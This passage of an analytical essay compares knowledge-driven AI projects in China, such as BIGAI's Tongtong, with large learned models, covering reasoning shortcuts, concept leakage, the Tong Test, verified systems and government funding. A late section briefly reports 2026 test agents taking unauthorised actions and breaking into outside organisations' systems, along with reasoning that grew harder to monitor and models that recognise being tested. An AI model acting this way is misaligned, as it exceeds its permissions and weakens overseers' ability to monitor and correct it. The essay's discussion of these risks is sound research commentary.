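This is the best experimental support for Zhu's answer to Russell, because people who received explanations gave feedback that moved the robots' values closer to the right ones. But BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) overstates the result by reporting that the robot had aligned with the user's values as early as 25% of the way into the game. The scouts' estimates stopped improving much at about that point, when many pairs of goals were still in the wrong order.

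The experiment also compares scouts that explain themselves with scouts that don't, so it doesn't test whether an explicit architecture works better than an opaque one. A learned agent that explained its plans might bring some of the same benefit. But it might lack one advantage of the scouts, whose software builds each explanation from the value estimates it uses to choose routes. The explanation therefore can't easily differ from the actual basis for the decision, whereas a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. An experiment with both kinds of scout could measure how much that advantage matters.

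Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even on questions covering both confidence in the scouts and the chance of a harmful outcome. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to distrust the scouts, because they always reached their destination and were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes. For the same reason, we can't learn from the game whether better mutual understanding prevents catastrophes. The researchers leave even its effect on ordinary task performance for later work.

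The scouts' learning method also assumes a cooperative commander with acceptable aims. A commander who wanted the scouts to do harm could use the same method to teach them to value it, as far as the list of goals allowed.

### Right sums from wrong digits

When a scout reports that it values time, its designers know what "time" refers to, because they defined all four goals. Many neurosymbolic systems instead have to learn what their symbols refer to, and reasoning shortcuts arise when they learn the wrong meanings but still give correct answers.

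In the standard example, a neural network reads pictures of two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. During training, the system sees the correct sum but not the correct digits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that if the only training example is a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5, the network could equally well read them as 1 and 4.

More examples narrow the options, but may still leave several. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) treats a small training set as a system of equations. Let c₀ be the number that the network reads when it sees a handwritten 0, and so on:

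- c₀ + c₆ = 6
- c₄ + c₆ = 10
- c₂ + c₈ = 10
- c₄ + c₈ = 12

The training sums give four equations with five unknowns, so they can't determine the digits. In one unintended solution, the network reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7. Every training sum is still right, since 1 + 5 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. If the network must read each picture as a whole number from 0 to 9, there are six solutions, the intended one and five shortcuts.

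The fault appears when someone uses the system for anything else. If this network is shown a 2 and a 4, it reads them as 3 and 5 and answers 8. Its log would list 3 and 5, the rule of addition and a correct calculation. Training for longer on the same examples wouldn't help, because the network already answers them all correctly.

Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible without matching the true concepts. For simple cases, they show how to count shortcuts by listing every way of mapping true concepts to learned ones and keeping those for which the rule still gives the right answer on every training example. Every remaining mapping except the true one is a shortcut.

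They then measured how often real systems fall into them. In one test, the systems trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The table gives some of the results and those for the driving scenes.

| Task and method | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, logic as a training penalty (Semantic Loss) | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digit sums, fuzzy logic as a training penalty (Logic Tensor Networks) | 98.1 | 0.3 |
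| The same, with some correct digits supplied and a term that spreads predictions over all digits | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Driving scenes, with a logic layer that enforces the rules (DeepProbLog) | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with correct concepts supplied | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A system can therefore get almost every sum right while misreading nearly every digit. The driving result is less extreme but more worrying, because the logic layer guarantees that the chosen actions obey the safety rules, whatever the car has misread. For example, the car never chooses to stop and move forward at once.

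Marconato and colleagues give an example of the harm this could do. Suppose a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians learns to label pedestrians as red lights. It still stops every time it should, so even a complete set of test scenes would reveal nothing wrong. Engineers then reuse the same concepts in an ambulance and add a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. The rule is sensible and easy to read, but it lets the ambulance drive towards pedestrians because the system labels them as red lights.

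As with the medicine robot's doubled dose, a reasonable edit does the damage because nobody has checked the concept behind the label.

### What removes the shortcuts

One remedy is to add knowledge. In the equations above, adding just the fact that 0 + 2 = 2 would leave only the intended solution. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) applies the same idea in a series of digit tasks with more and more sums of this kind.

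Adding a second task can also help a system learn the right concepts. Two digits that add up to 5 could be 1 and 4, and two that multiply to 6 could be 1 and 6, but if both facts hold, the digits must be 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of digits and found concept scores of about 0 when the systems learned only sums, between 38 and 78 when they learned only products, and above 98 when they learned both. This supports the case for explicit knowledge, since adding more of it improved what the network learned. But someone has to find a second task that rules out the relevant mistakes, which is much harder for a concept like "pedestrian" than for a digit like "3".

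The design of the network matters as well. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on every possible pair of digits, and between 83% and 100% of those with near-perfect answers still used shortcuts. When the network had to read each digit separately, none did. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes the full addition task as provably free of shortcuts, which seems to contradict the high figures. Both results can be true if the proof covers only networks that read one digit at a time. Such a network must read 0 correctly to get 0 + 0 = 0, and must then read every other digit correctly to get 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on. A network that looks at both pictures together can misread digits and still get the right sum, for example by reading a 2 and a 3 as 1 and 4 only when they appear side by side.

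Reading concepts separately isn't enough to prevent shortcuts when the training set leaves out many combinations. In the test with 16 pairs, every system read its digits separately and still learned shortcuts. Separate reading is also harder to arrange in a street scene, where one picture contains the pedestrian, the light and everything else.

The most direct remedy is to tell the system what the concepts are. Marconato and colleagues call this very powerful in theory, but it was not reliable on its own in the test with 16 pairs, and the best combination of remedies varied by system. It also requires people to label scenes, which brings back the kind of labour that slowed expert systems, when people had to write rules. In the driving data, the labels wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many scenes, and the systems learned that mistake. Marconato and colleagues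 conclude that there is no general recipe for avoiding shortcuts.

### Concept leakage

A concept can also carry information that its name does not describe. A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts, then calculates its answer from those scores alone, so its errors should be easy to correct. If a bird-identification model wrongly reports a white throat, an expert can change that score and let the model recalculate.

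But the scores are usually decimals rather than a plain yes or no. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model scores "white throat" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A reader would take both as a yes, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart, and that difference may come from the wings or from the trees in the background. Researchers call this concept leakage. Unlike with a reasoning shortcut, the label "white throat" may be correct and still leave out some of the information the model is using.

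Leakage makes corrections less predictable. If an expert raises the score from 0.91 to 1, she means to confirm that the throat is white, but she may also push the model towards the other species, because she has overwritten a signal she didn't know was there.

Researchers can check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and testing the model again. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, up to 20 percentage points would have depended on information in the decimals. Some of that drop might not be leakage, since a score of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about a blurred photograph. Designers can prevent leakage through the decimals by passing only rounded scores to the final layer, but this also discards the information about uncertainty.

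One model in the driving experiment, a variant of the concept bottleneck, is designed to learn extra, unnamed concepts and use them along with the 21 named ones. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, the highest concept score in the comparison. But someone who read all 21 named concepts would still not know everything behind the model's decision.

The Semantic Loss system, which predicts answers with a separate neural layer, is an even clearer case in the digit results. As the researchers tried different remedies, its score on concepts, the digits a person could read, ranged from 0.1 to 61.5, while its score on answers stayed above 99. The readable digits had little to do with how well the system added, although the designers intended them to matter.

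### A general agent against a large model

None of these experiments compares a knowledge-driven general agent with an equally capable large learned model and counts the harm each does. The test of BIGAI's ValuePlanner comes closest, but its designers did not measure how often an agent hurt anyone or how quickly a person could stop it.

A useful comparison would have to match the agents for ability, because a weak agent can look safe simply by failing to do much. The researchers would also have to plant faults in the agents, such as a wrong value weight or a misread concept, without telling the supervisors where the faults were. They could then count the harmful actions the supervisors failed to stop and time the repairs. The scouting game could be adapted for this by allowing the scouts to fail badly and adding a group of scouts run by a language model.

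Such a test would need many trials if the harms were rare. For example, if one design caused harm in 2% of trials and the other in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Simulation could supply that many trials cheaply, but enough human supervisors would be harder to find. The two robot studies had 30 and 45 people per group.

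## Working systems and the record of large models

Tongtong, a virtual girl, is BIGAI's attempt at the general agent that Zhu Songchun describes. The institute demonstrated it at a forum in Beijing in April 2024 and released version 3.0 on 29 March 2026. In its 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"), BIGAI writes that Tongtong combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic. It also claims that Tongtong learns more efficiently, acts more independently and is easier to explain than large models, but the brochure includes no measurements to support these comparisons.

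### A lost cat in AI Town

Version 3.0 runs in a simulated district called AI Town. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026), in *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果*, reports that the district covers 12 million square metres and has more than 2,000 kinds of object agents can handle. In the launch demonstration, Tongtong had to find a cat's owner by walking the streets and talking to other simulated characters. BIGAI engineer Wu Yu said Tongtong makes a new plan at once if somebody moves an object or starts a conversation. When it has several tasks, it ranks them by their importance and its own values, without human intervention.

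Ordering Tongtong to abandon the cat halfway through would have been a better test of control. An agent that sets its own priorities may be useful in a home, but its owner also needs to know whether it will set them aside when told to.

Wu made a stronger claim in He Liang's 2026 report for Science and Technology Daily, *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*. Wu said that Tongtong displays its whole reasoning process, which makes its decisions explainable and traceable and avoids "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) at the root. The report also says that Tongtong learns on its own from books, videos and web searches. That makes hallucinations harder to rule out, because a fully traceable argument can start from a false claim on a website. It also means that nobody has approved much of what the agent knows, even if all of it is readable.

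BIGAI says Tongtong's abilities are at the level of a child of five or six, citing "many comparison tests" (machine translation). The brochure and the two press reports give no scores and do not name any outside body that ran the tests.

*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with 115 indoor scenes and a connected outdoor city. Its source code is public, so other researchers can check the simulator and run their own agents in it. But to check Tongtong's mental age, they would also need the agent itself and its test results.

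The platform can also make symbol grounding much easier than it is in a real home. It supplies correct information about each scene, including labels for common objects and maps that outline them in the image. An agent that uses these labels never has to recognise a cup, so its success in the simulator would be weak evidence that its concept of "cup", let alone "distress", matches ours.

In August 2026 BIGAI showed a robot called Tongxiaoyu, which its developers describe as Tongtong's physical form. Han Yangmei reports in China Science Daily (2026) that the team moved the agent's complete cognitive architecture into the robot. Tongxiaoyu presented a set of slides, answered people who interrupted, and resumed its talk at the right place. This is evidence that the system can work outside the simulator, but a slide presentation carries little risk of injury, so it is a weak test of safety.

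### What the Tong Test measures

BIGAI's Tong Test has five levels, L1 to L5, covering vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. It also has a scale of values that runs from an agent's survival needs up to the values of a group. Peng and colleagues define each task in the test by a set of starting states and a set of target states:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = { s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k }

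Here s is a state of the simulated world, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. If the task is to clear a table, f₁ might count the cups on it, with a target of 0. A goal written this way is precise enough for a computer to score, and it allows for the many different ways a table can end up clear.

But an agent could also meet that target by throwing the cups out of the window. The test designer can add features for broken cups and injuries to passers-by, but the score reflects only the features on the list. A high score is therefore evidence of safety only for the harms that somebody thought of, and safety specifications have the same problem.

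Peng and colleagues also argue that no number of tasks makes an agent general, because if N tasks are not enough, N + 1 will not be either. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what large language models lack, uses the same argument. The argument counts against any finite test, including one that BIGAI runs on its own agent. However, Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that such tests are useful for evaluating systems in progress, as long as nobody treats them as "definitive measurement devices".

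### Eight household tasks

The most detailed published results from this programme are about other companies' models. They appear in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-wrote. The researchers first asked parents of children aged three to six to rate 124 behaviours from −2 (cannot do it at all) to 2 (can do it fully), and received 333 valid answers. One item was whether a child would warn a parent who is carrying a pile of books towards a puddle.

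They then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Chinese models, Qwen and Doubao, on eight tasks in a simulated home. Each model received an instruction, a picture from the agent's viewpoint, a description of the objects and a list of possible actions, and returned a sequence of actions. Each model attempted each task ten times, and researchers marked each attempt out of 10, giving a total out of 100 for each task.

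Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 on every task. Some of the models matched the children at packing a suitcase, also scoring above 50. The models scored around 30 at understanding buttons, tidying a desk, choosing a gift, and sorting and counting objects, and lower still at building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and cleaning a room. GPT-4o had the highest score on five of the eight tasks.

This is reasonable evidence that those models performed poorly in a simulated home. It is much weaker evidence of how they compare with children, because the children never did the tasks. The children's scores came from their parents' opinions, while the models worked through an interface that BIGAI built. Peng, He and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on parents' judgement, marked the models by hand and did not measure how reliable the marking was.

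They also left out tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten and tests of memory or calculation. That makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses, but the remaining tasks can't give a fair mental age, which is hard to assign when abilities are very uneven.

The models are also old. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude date from the summer of 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

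The paper gives no score for Tongtong. It says no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, which corresponds roughly to a child from birth to six. An agent could reach the average level of a five-year-old without having all of these abilities, so this doesn't strictly contradict BIGAI's claim. But the claim would be much easier to believe if Tongtong had taken the same eight tests.

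The researchers propose to test general abilities first, then specialised ones, and finally an agent's performance in real industries, including its safety and stability. They have carried out only the first stage, so they have not yet tested safety. Even an accurate mental age would not show that an agent is safe, since a child with the normal abilities of a six-year-old can still be unsafe with a stove.

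### RealAI protects the networks that Zhang Bo criticised

Zhang Bo's programme has led to a commercial product, though not a general agent. RealAI, a Beijing company, developed a security platform with technical support from Tsinghua University. China Daily describes the platform as based on Zhang's third-generation theory and reports its use in government, finance, the industrial internet and critical infrastructure. The platform tests AI systems by attacking them, helps defend them, and detects deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). It also offers privacy computing, which lets organisations analyse data without exposing it.

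The attack and defence tools address the kind of weakness that Zhang's group demonstrated with the photograph of the Alps. A bank could use such tools to test whether a slightly altered photograph fools its face recognition, then strengthen the network before a criminal tries it. Deepfake detection addresses misuse, which the safety claims in the group's papers did not cover.

But the bank would still have a neural network. Nothing in China Daily's description suggests that customers replace their networks with Zhang's three connected spaces of features, vectors and symbols. If the platform works well, that would be evidence that people can make learned systems more robust from outside, which would slightly weaken the case for a new architecture. China Daily reports "great economic and social benefits" but doesn't give the share of attacks that the platform stops.

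### Why a checker can be strict about proofs

The Western camp's clearest success is AlphaProof, a system in which the program Lean must verify every proof the neural network writes. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the network might write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite this as 2(m + n), which is even. Lean checks that each line follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If the network wrote 2(m × n) instead, Lean would reject that step, however high a probability the network gave it. Anyone with a copy of the proof can run the check again, so outsiders don't have to trust the developer's measurements.

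Even here, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless user could prove a theorem about this subtraction and think it applied to a bank balance. This mistake is fairly easy to fix, because the definition is short and public.

Mathematics suits this method for two more reasons. The text of a proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, so Lean can check it without information about the outside world. And a failed attempt uses only computing time, so the network can keep trying without making Lean any more likely to accept a false proof.

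Repeated attempts are much riskier with a checker that relies on cameras and an incomplete model of the world. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. If a planner submits 10,000 different harmful plans and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%.

Fields with well-understood physics lie between these cases. Engineers already use verified backup controllers in aircraft and spacecraft. Grosvenor and colleagues report further results for GURU, their company's system. In one test, a learned model worked under a validated calculation of orbits to estimate the risk of collisions in space. It did better than four other methods, including language models fully trained for the task. They conclude that the trustworthy design "gives up nothing in accuracy". This is plausible here because the laws of orbital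 motion are well known. It would be much harder to support for a household, and even in space, the laws of motion can't predict whether an operator will decide to move a satellite.

"Verified" can also mean something weaker than it does in Lean. BIGAI's brochure describes its joint laboratory with Tsinghua, which claims to have solved the problem of making intelligent robot controllers verifiable and safe. The reported rate of constraint violations is below 5%. That may be good engineering for a fast-moving robot, but a proof would have to rule out violations or put a justified bound on the harm they cause.

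### Predictions that large models have overtaken

Peng and colleagues wrote in their Tong Test paper that large language models were "confined to the language domain" and could not generate their own tasks from values. The first claim is out of date. In the later BIGAI study, models responded to pictures with sequences of actions, and some packed a suitcase about as well as parents thought a six-year-old could.

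Some Western criticisms have aged in a similar way, such as Marcus's examples from GPT-2. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found language models often plan unreliably when correctness must be guaranteed. Current models plan much better, but their higher success rate does not provide the guarantees that the analysis was partly about.

The predictions about what large models would never be able to do have therefore proved less accurate than the warnings about control. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took actions that nobody had authorised, and some of them got into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies disclosed such incidents. The agents were working on tasks they had been given, so this isn't quite the self-driven behaviour that Peng and colleagues said was missing, but it is close enough to be worrying.

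The incidents support the concern, shared by the Chinese and Western critics, that a learned system can be very capable while its developers cannot reliably predict or limit what it does. The incidents don't show that a knowledge-driven agent would have behaved better, because nobody has built one with the same abilities and given it the same opportunities. An agent that leaves its test environment has found a gap in the barriers around it, and one with readable values might find the same gap.

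A lack of reported incidents also does not show that Tongtong is safer. Large models have more chances to do damage because they have far more users and far more access to real computers. A demonstration in a simulated town offers few of the opportunities for harm that an agent has on the internet. Even if an average of one in 100 demonstrations caused harm, BIGAI would have about a 5% chance of running 300 without any.

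### When the written reasoning is harder to monitor

Many large models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and look for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in late 2026, was harder to monitor. This also supports the critics, since it suggests that developers can't count on reasoning staying readable as models become more capable. A company that uses written reasoning as a safeguard may have to retest it with every new model.

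The steps a model writes out may also be a poor record of how it reached its answer. Grosvenor and colleagues cite Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, who argues that the same word-prediction process produces both the steps and the answer. He wants a separate, lasting record of what a system believes, and an account of how it actually reached its conclusion rather than one composed afterwards.

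Tongtong's displayed reasoning should have to meet the same standard. A symbolic planner can meet it for the steps it carries out itself, because the listed steps are the calculation. If a neural network chose the goal or wrote the explanation, the display could be as misleading as a language model's stated reasoning. BIGAI could test this by changing one displayed reason and running the scene again. If Tongtong says it is looking for the cat's owner because it values helping people, lowering that value should make it less likely to keep looking. If nothing changes, the stated reason probably did little to cause the behaviour.

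### Reading a model after training

Some researchers hope to make a large model readable without replacing it, by working out what its internal states mean. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes at every step, and some patterns in them correspond to things people have words for. Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations concerns internal states that can be put into words. If such methods became reliable, a supervisor might learn from the numbers that a model had recognised that it was being tested, even if this did not appear in its written reasoning.

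Translating a large model's internal patterns into readable terms is a serious alternative to knowledge-driven AI, because it would offer some of the same benefits while keeping the model's abilities. It would also weaken the argument that developers have to build readability in from the start. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations still applies to a translation that merely sounds right, but researchers can test a translation by intervening on the model. If they find a pattern that seems to mean "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. A change would be evidence that the pattern matters, although suppressing it might also have disturbed something else.

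By definition, the approach leaves out anything the model represents in a form that nobody can put into words, and a strange plan by a very capable model might depend on just that part. Coverage is a problem even for ordinary concepts. Someone who has found 1,000 meaningful patterns in a large model doesn't know whether they account for most of its behaviour or only a little, whereas an engineer reading the Bosch robot's torque table knows when she has seen every limit in it. Explicit designs keep an advantage here, but only for the parts of a system that are explicit.

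### How much of each system is learned

CSET reports that BIGAI chose not to pursue very large language models, but its systems still contain many learned components. In ValuePlanner, a language model chooses the goals. Sun and colleagues combine rules with large language models to control the background characters in their simulated world. BIGAI's expressive robot face, Tongxiang, uses a model trained on large-scale video of human expressions. The Beijing Municipal Government reported in *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) that BIGAI's humanoid robots learn backflips in two stages of training.

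Zhang Bo's former co-author Zhu Jun has gone further in this direction. His company, Shengshu Technology, builds world models that help robots play chess and fold clothes. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *AI创新加速落地 硬核成果重构产业生态*, report his view that such models need large-scale data and an architecture that scales. The company trains them first on unlabelled material, with internet video as the largest source, and then on a small amount of carefully labelled data. This is close to how large models are usually trained. It is consistent with the 2020 paper, which recommended improving deep learning alongside the work on explicit knowledge. Of the two, Zhu was developing deep learning commercially in 2026.

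None of this makes the systems unsafe. A robot can reasonably use a learned controller to keep its balance, since no one could write down every movement of a backflip. But if safety is supposed to come from an architecture that people can read, BIGAI can claim it only for the decisions that the readable parts make or can block. For everything else, BIGAI has to test the learned parts, limit their access and watch for failures, as the developers of large models do.

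Western hybrids such as AlphaProof and GURU differ mainly in how much authority they give the learned parts. GURU's designers keep language models out of consequential decisions but use them to translate an operator's request into the system's formal language. Suppose an operator asks GURU to keep a satellite clear of debris for the whole weekend, and the language model enters only Saturday. The rules engine and the physics solver could work perfectly and still leave the satellite unprotected on Sunday, unless the operator reads the translation before approving it.

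## Official documents and funding: whose control, and for what purpose

Governments in China, the United States and Britain all fund research on AI that people can understand or control. Their documents use "control" to mean a person's ability to stop or correct a machine, a country's independence from foreign suppliers, or a state's power over what its citizens read and say. The safety arguments of Zhang Bo, Zhu Songchun and their Western counterparts concern only the first of these, so a government can want "controllable AI" for reasons unrelated to those arguments.

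### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted to use laws, ethical criteria, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Officials can apply all of these to a large language model as well as to one of Zhu's agents. Xinhua reports nothing in the speech that favours explicit knowledge over learning from data.

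Xi also called for an "autonomously controllable" base of AI chips and software. The Chinese word *kekong*, "controllable", appears in both phrases, but here it means that foreigners can't cut off the supply. An opaque model that runs entirely on Chinese chips would meet this demand even if nobody could predict what it would do. IBM's two loan rules, whose answers a clerk can always predict, would not meet it if they ran on an American computer.

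*AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, says "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI was not a new theme at this session. It still interprets the session as a strong signal that the leadership is paying more attention to both development and safety.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to an international conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) said more directly that AI should be "always under human control", that governments should prevent malicious use, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. In the same passage he said that AI must not erode the uniqueness of each country's culture. An engineer writing an agent's value functions may have to choose between these last two aims. Suppose a sick man asks his household agent to keep a diagnosis from his children, in a place where it is customary to tell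 the family. Neither "common values" nor respect for local culture settles whether the agent should keep the secret.

### What China's science foundation pays for

The closest official match to Zhang Bo's ideas is a research programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research. In its *Guide to the 2022 Annual Projects*, the foundation said that deep learning is hard to explain, is easily fooled by altered inputs, and needs a lot of data and computing power. It wanted to combine rules with learning and end the "black box". Zhang's group had identified much the same problems and proposed the same general solution two years earlier.

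The projects themselves are more varied. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) invites work that combines logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically, which is close to what AlphaProof does. Another topic, a "humanlike cognitive learning framework", covers robots that build causal models and acquire physical common sense, and would suit Zhu's institute. The same call also offers one of its largest grants for training a large model from scratch, with at least seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens (pieces of text).

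The *Guide to the 2026 Annual Projects* (2026) leans further towards deep learning and its uses in science. Its seven smaller topics include neural networks that respect geometric symmetry, designs for fusion reactors, and enzymes and other biological components that survive extreme heat or acid. The guide keeps the general aim of combining rules with learning, but none of the seven is about general reasoning with explicit knowledge.

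One of the larger 2026 projects resembles guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that combines learning from data with physical laws, and a robot that uses this model to plan under limits on risk. The finished system must succeed in at least 85% of attempts on three kinds of task, including object handling and navigation. Its predictions may violate key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, at most 5% of the time.

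These are reasonable research targets, but they fall far short of a guarantee. The guide does not specify what counts as one prediction. If each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a physical law, a plan that relied on 20 predictions would avoid violations only about 36% of the time. The 85% target also does not limit what happens in the other 15% of cases, when the robot might stop or might drop something on someone. The planned world model is a network with roughly ten billion parameters, too many for anyone to audit one by one.

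The sums are modest too. The table shows the direct costs that the foundation planned to cover in each call, in millions of yuan.

| Type of project | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Small exploratory projects | about 15 at 0.4 | none |
| Key support projects | about 6 at 3 | about 5 at 2 |
| Large integration projects | about 3 at 8–12 | about 4 at 3–5 |
| Total | 48–60 | 22–30 |

The 2025 total is about $7 million to $8 million. The 2026 call is half the size, perhaps because the programme is winding down. For comparison, the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2022 guide to its "new generation AI" projects set aside 472 million yuan for 16 research tasks in a single year. One of those tasks was a study of how to legislate for trustworthy AI, but the programme as a whole aimed to take the lead in AI technology. Explainable AI has official support in China, but these figures don't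 suggest that the state has committed heavily to it.

The foundation also wants explainability for purposes beyond safety. It justifies the programme by the need to support China's "dominant" position in international scientific competition. One 2025 topic uses explainable methods to work out the steps in complex chemical reactions, so the explanation is meant to inform chemists rather than restrain an AI agent. For a 2026 project, the foundation asks for at least three prototype aerospace engines of different thrust. The guide does not mention military use, though better engines would interest an air force.

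In November 2024 the foundation issued a separate call on the frontiers of data science and AI, which starts "from logic, rules and rationality" (machine translation). In it, the foundation warns against blind competition over computing power, asks for a "reliable and controllable" framework for governing AI, and encourages researchers to test their work on Chinese hardware and software. This is the official language closest to that of the knowledge-driven camp, but a wish to save computing power may explain it as well as concern for safety does. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a method that needs less computing power would be valuable there even if it were no easier to control.

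### Zhu's independent path

Zhu Songchun, who sits on the national committee of China's main political advisory body, made the strategic case himself in a January 2025 interview with Economic View, an outlet run by a state news agency. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, translated the article, which mostly summarises his remarks and quotes him in places.

Zhu argued that the race for general AI is also a "struggle for global confidence and for control of the narrative". In his account, Americans have persuaded the world that big data, computing power and advanced chips are barriers other countries cannot overcome. Investors therefore send their money to the United States, companies elsewhere lose confidence, and the gap widens. He argued that China should escape this cycle by developing its own theory of AI instead of imitating the West, and create "world-class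 technology through Chinese thought".

Whether Zhu's economic argument is right has no bearing on whether the CUV framework works or his agents are safe. He makes his technical claims separately, and says that the Tong Test offers solutions to safety and governance problems, but the article gives no results.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. This supported Zhu's view that the barriers were lower than people believed. But the model was a large language model, so its success also weakened his case that China needs a different kind of AI to compete.

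One of Zhu's proposals is to help officials govern by using AI to build large simulations of society. Officials could use them to run experiments that are otherwise impossible in the humanities and social sciences, and to explore forms of governance suited to China. A readable simulation might help officials avoid bad policies. It could equally help them foresee and prevent a protest, and would be more effective at this if it modelled what people want more accurately.

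### Whether the values are the Party's

If an agent acts on explicit values, whoever writes them has a good deal of power. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), concludes that the Chinese government sponsors research to put values into AI. They say the government wants to guide how AI learns by itself, make it safe, and ensure that it reflects "the needs of the people and the state".

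They then go further in interpreting Zhu. In their reading, large models are hard to censor because nobody can see how they work, and China's rulers fear being undermined by such models. They say Zhu's alternative would be "driven by socialist Party values" and would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

The statements Hannas and colleagues quote from Zhu are much milder. He says that whether large models understand human values determines whether people can use them safely in areas that matter to the economy and people's livelihoods, and that trust between people rests on shared values. The Tong Test's scale of values does not mention the Party, and Peng and colleagues want agents to follow the values of society as a whole. Since the Party claims to represent society as a whole, this doesn't rule out Party values, but Hannas and colleagues are inferring them; Zhu doesn't propose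 them.

The report's lead author was the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and it ends by recommending that the US government fund alternatives to large models and watch Chinese research more closely. A finding that China has a promising and threatening alternative supports both recommendations. However, the report is open about its method, and experts from outside CSET reviewed it. It started with 78 papers on general AI and large models, rejected 15 as off topic, and highlighted 24 of the remaining 63 because they address the weaknesses of large models. This selection shows that many prominent Chinese researchers see these weaknesses, but it can't show how common the view is, and it is not evidence about the Party's motives.

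Other analysts read Chinese policy differently. In its own introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), which covers a Politburo meeting about the internet that November, CSET judges that Xi sees AI more as an aid to the Party's control online than as a threat to it. If so, fear of large models is a weaker motive than Hannas and colleagues suggest. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, one contributor argues that the government would rather spread AI through the economy and widen access to computing power than back "handpicked AGI champions". On that reading, Zhu's institute is one of many AI projects the government supports.

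The Chinese government has also not waited for AI whose values people can read before allowing its use. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies offer large language models under those rules.

Even so, the concern behind the CSET report is sound. With an explicit list of values, an official could check in minutes which values an agent is supposed to follow, and order a change. If the government published the list, citizens could also see that a value had been added. Neither Zhu's framework nor the foundation's guides determines who may read or edit the list.

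### American and British money

Western governments also have mixed motives. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage the machines they work with, and its intended users included intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous systems.

DARPA's history of AI closely resembles Zhang Bo's. DARPA describes a first wave of handcrafted knowledge, a second of statistical learning, and a third in which machines would understand context and explain their decisions. In 2018 the agency announced more than $2 billion for a campaign to bring about the third wave. A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, aims to build hybrid systems reliable enough for military missions.

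Control in these programmes means a commander's control. If an operator could see why a drone had picked out a vehicle and could call off the strike, that would protect a family the drone had mistaken for soldiers. It would not protect people the operator meant to kill, who would be in more danger from a drone that reliably followed orders. The armed forces set the system's goal, just as the Party could set a Chinese agent's values.

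The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) work is closer to safety research in the ordinary sense. In 2023 it started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The programme concerns systems that learn, so it is not based on the idea that safety requires a knowledge-driven design. The *Science of Safe AI* workshop was also an NSF event.

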